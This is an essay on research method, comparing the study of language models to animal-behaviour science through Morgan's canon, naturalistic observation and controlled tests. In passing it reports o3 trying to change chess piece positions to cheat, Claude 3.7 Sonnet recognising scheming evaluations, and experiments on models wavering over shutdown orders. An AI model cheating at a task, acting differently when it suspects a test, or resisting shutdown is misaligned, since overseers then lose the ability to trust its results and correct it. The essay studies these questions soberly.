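In 1882 George Romanes, a friend of Charles Darwin, published accounts of scorpions attempting suicide and foxes taking revenge. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan responded to this kind of story with a rule now called Morgan's canon. Under this rule, scientists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly well.

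Such stories are even more tempting with language models than with foxes, because the models write in fluent English about their own reasons. Cloos and colleagues call this a privilege that students of animals lack, but it can also mislead researchers. Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation based on what its models had written. One island agent finished a spiral of cubes, wrote that it was resting on the edge of its galaxy, and then answered each automatic prompt to continue with a single full stop. The researchers label this behaviour "resting", but it could equally be what a model produces when a program keeps prompting it and it has nothing to add. They list observable signs of play, such as self-imposed rules and repetition with variation, but leave open whether the agents enjoy anything.

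Restraint is easier to practise when researchers can easily rerun a model, because they can test the plainer explanation instead of just preferring it. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control, which takes a few minutes to write, for experiments in which a model wavers between its task and an order to shut down. The researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert, then lets it learn that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

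Sometimes the evidence supports the less innocent explanation. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat at chess, because it attempted to change the positions of the pieces in 74% of games. They object only to a definition of cheating that also included unexpected moves, which may have been bad moves.

Morgan's canon doesn't transfer perfectly to language models, because Morgan ranked mental processes by their place in evolution and models have no such ranking. Pretending to have a goal would seem more advanced than having one in an animal, but for a model trained on human writing, playing a character with a goal may well be simpler. The rule is still useful because it requires researchers to name the duller explanation and try to rule it out.

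Restraint can also become an excuse for not looking. For decades behaviourists refused to discuss what animals think, and so missed abilities that other scientists later found in crows and bees. Asterisk describes a similar mistake about language models by Noam Chomsky, who had attacked the behaviourists' account of language. He wrote that ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. When readers tried the sentence, ChatGPT interpreted it correctly.

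### Staying out of the way

A researcher studying a language model doesn't need the naturalist's distance or camouflage, because the model can't hear her or remember earlier sessions. She can still influence it through what she writes.

A researcher's influence on a language model is easier to trace than a trainer's influence on a chimpanzee. Terrace had to go through hours of video to find the cues Nim's trainers were giving. Any hint from the researcher has to be in the context, because nothing else about her reaches the model. She can search the text for the hint, delete it and run the model again.

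The signs that a whole situation is a test are hard to remove. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, easily recognised when it was being tested for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers don't want). Rewriting the scenarios made them only modestly more realistic, because the clues were embedded in their style and structure. Logs of ordinary use are therefore still the best source for a researcher who wants to leave the model undisturbed.

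### Notebook first or test first?

In 2026 the writer Larissa Schiavo argued for more "LLM naturalism", which means watching models in their usual surroundings and taking notes, without running an experiment. The sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes her argument at length in *Naturalism in the study of LLMs*. She presents naturalism as one tool among several. She says good naturalists notice recurring patterns, name them and pass them on as questions to people who build controlled tests or study models' internals. She thinks observation has become more important now that models often recognise tests.

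Carrigan agrees but adds that models adapt to whoever is talking to them, far more than villagers adapt to a visiting anthropologist. Someone who takes notes on her own conversations with a model is therefore partly describing herself. He answers that researchers have to study models in real settings anyway and work through the problem.

Other researchers want controlled tests to come first. Summerfield and colleagues complain that studies of scheming often have no hypothesis and no control condition, and that people who worry about dangerous AI will be inclined to see it. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) takes up the criticism and cites work in which similar methods of detecting deception led to inconsistent conclusions. Because runs are now so easy to repeat, it might seem that researchers could skip recording observations and test everything.

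Controlled tests can't replace open-ended observation, because every test measures only what its designers thought of measuring. The hacking exercises were a controlled test with ten attempts per model at every task, and the scoring still treated B4's refusals as inability. Janmaat makes the same point about animals. A researcher who plays a recorded alarm call to a monkey has to know how monkeys respond to real ones, or she won't notice that the loudspeaker is distorting the sound. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that experiments on scheming also tend to resemble real life too little. It calls for more experiments with clear hypotheses, but also collects incidents from actual use.

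A more serious objection is that reading without a plan invites people to see human motives everywhere. *Working across species down on the farm* quotes Tinbergen's answer to this at a 1955 conference: "When I see my sticklebacks attack one another, I attack with them." He had once tried to suppress such feelings as unscientific, but came to think they were indispensable as a source of ideas, provided the scientist knew what she was doing and then checked the ideas. He called the checking the really scientific part. It often takes only an afternoon with a model, where it might take a season with sticklebacks, so researchers have little excuse for publishing the feeling without the check.

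Critics also say that reading produces anecdotes. Biologists use that word for reports of something seen once or a few times. *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* gives the example of a dingo that carried her dead puppy around for many days. Nobody can repeat that event to see whether most dingoes would do the same. If someone observing a model saved the context, she can rerun it and report how often the behavior occurs, so the observation need not stay an anecdote. Summerfield and colleagues similarly recommend that every striking example come with a count and a description of the circumstances.

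Schiavo is right about where to start, and her critics are right about what a reader can conclude before anyone has run a test. They still disagree about how much time to spend reading without a question in mind. The B4 case suggests that, at a minimum, nobody should publish a score without reading some of the transcripts behind it.

### What reruns might cost the subject

Biologists often do their experiments on great apes in zoos, partly because it may be wrong to interfere with endangered animals in the wild. Laws also limit what they may do to captive animals. In *Studying The Alien Mind*, Feuillade--Montixi noted that no such rules covered experiments on language models and that nobody knew whether any should. If models can suffer, researchers could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale because the experiments are so easy to repeat.

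Whether runs matter to the model is still an open question, and it affects how a researcher should think about doing large numbers of them. The thousandth rerun of one frightening scenario teaches her almost nothing, but if runs do matter to the model, it might do as much harm as the first.
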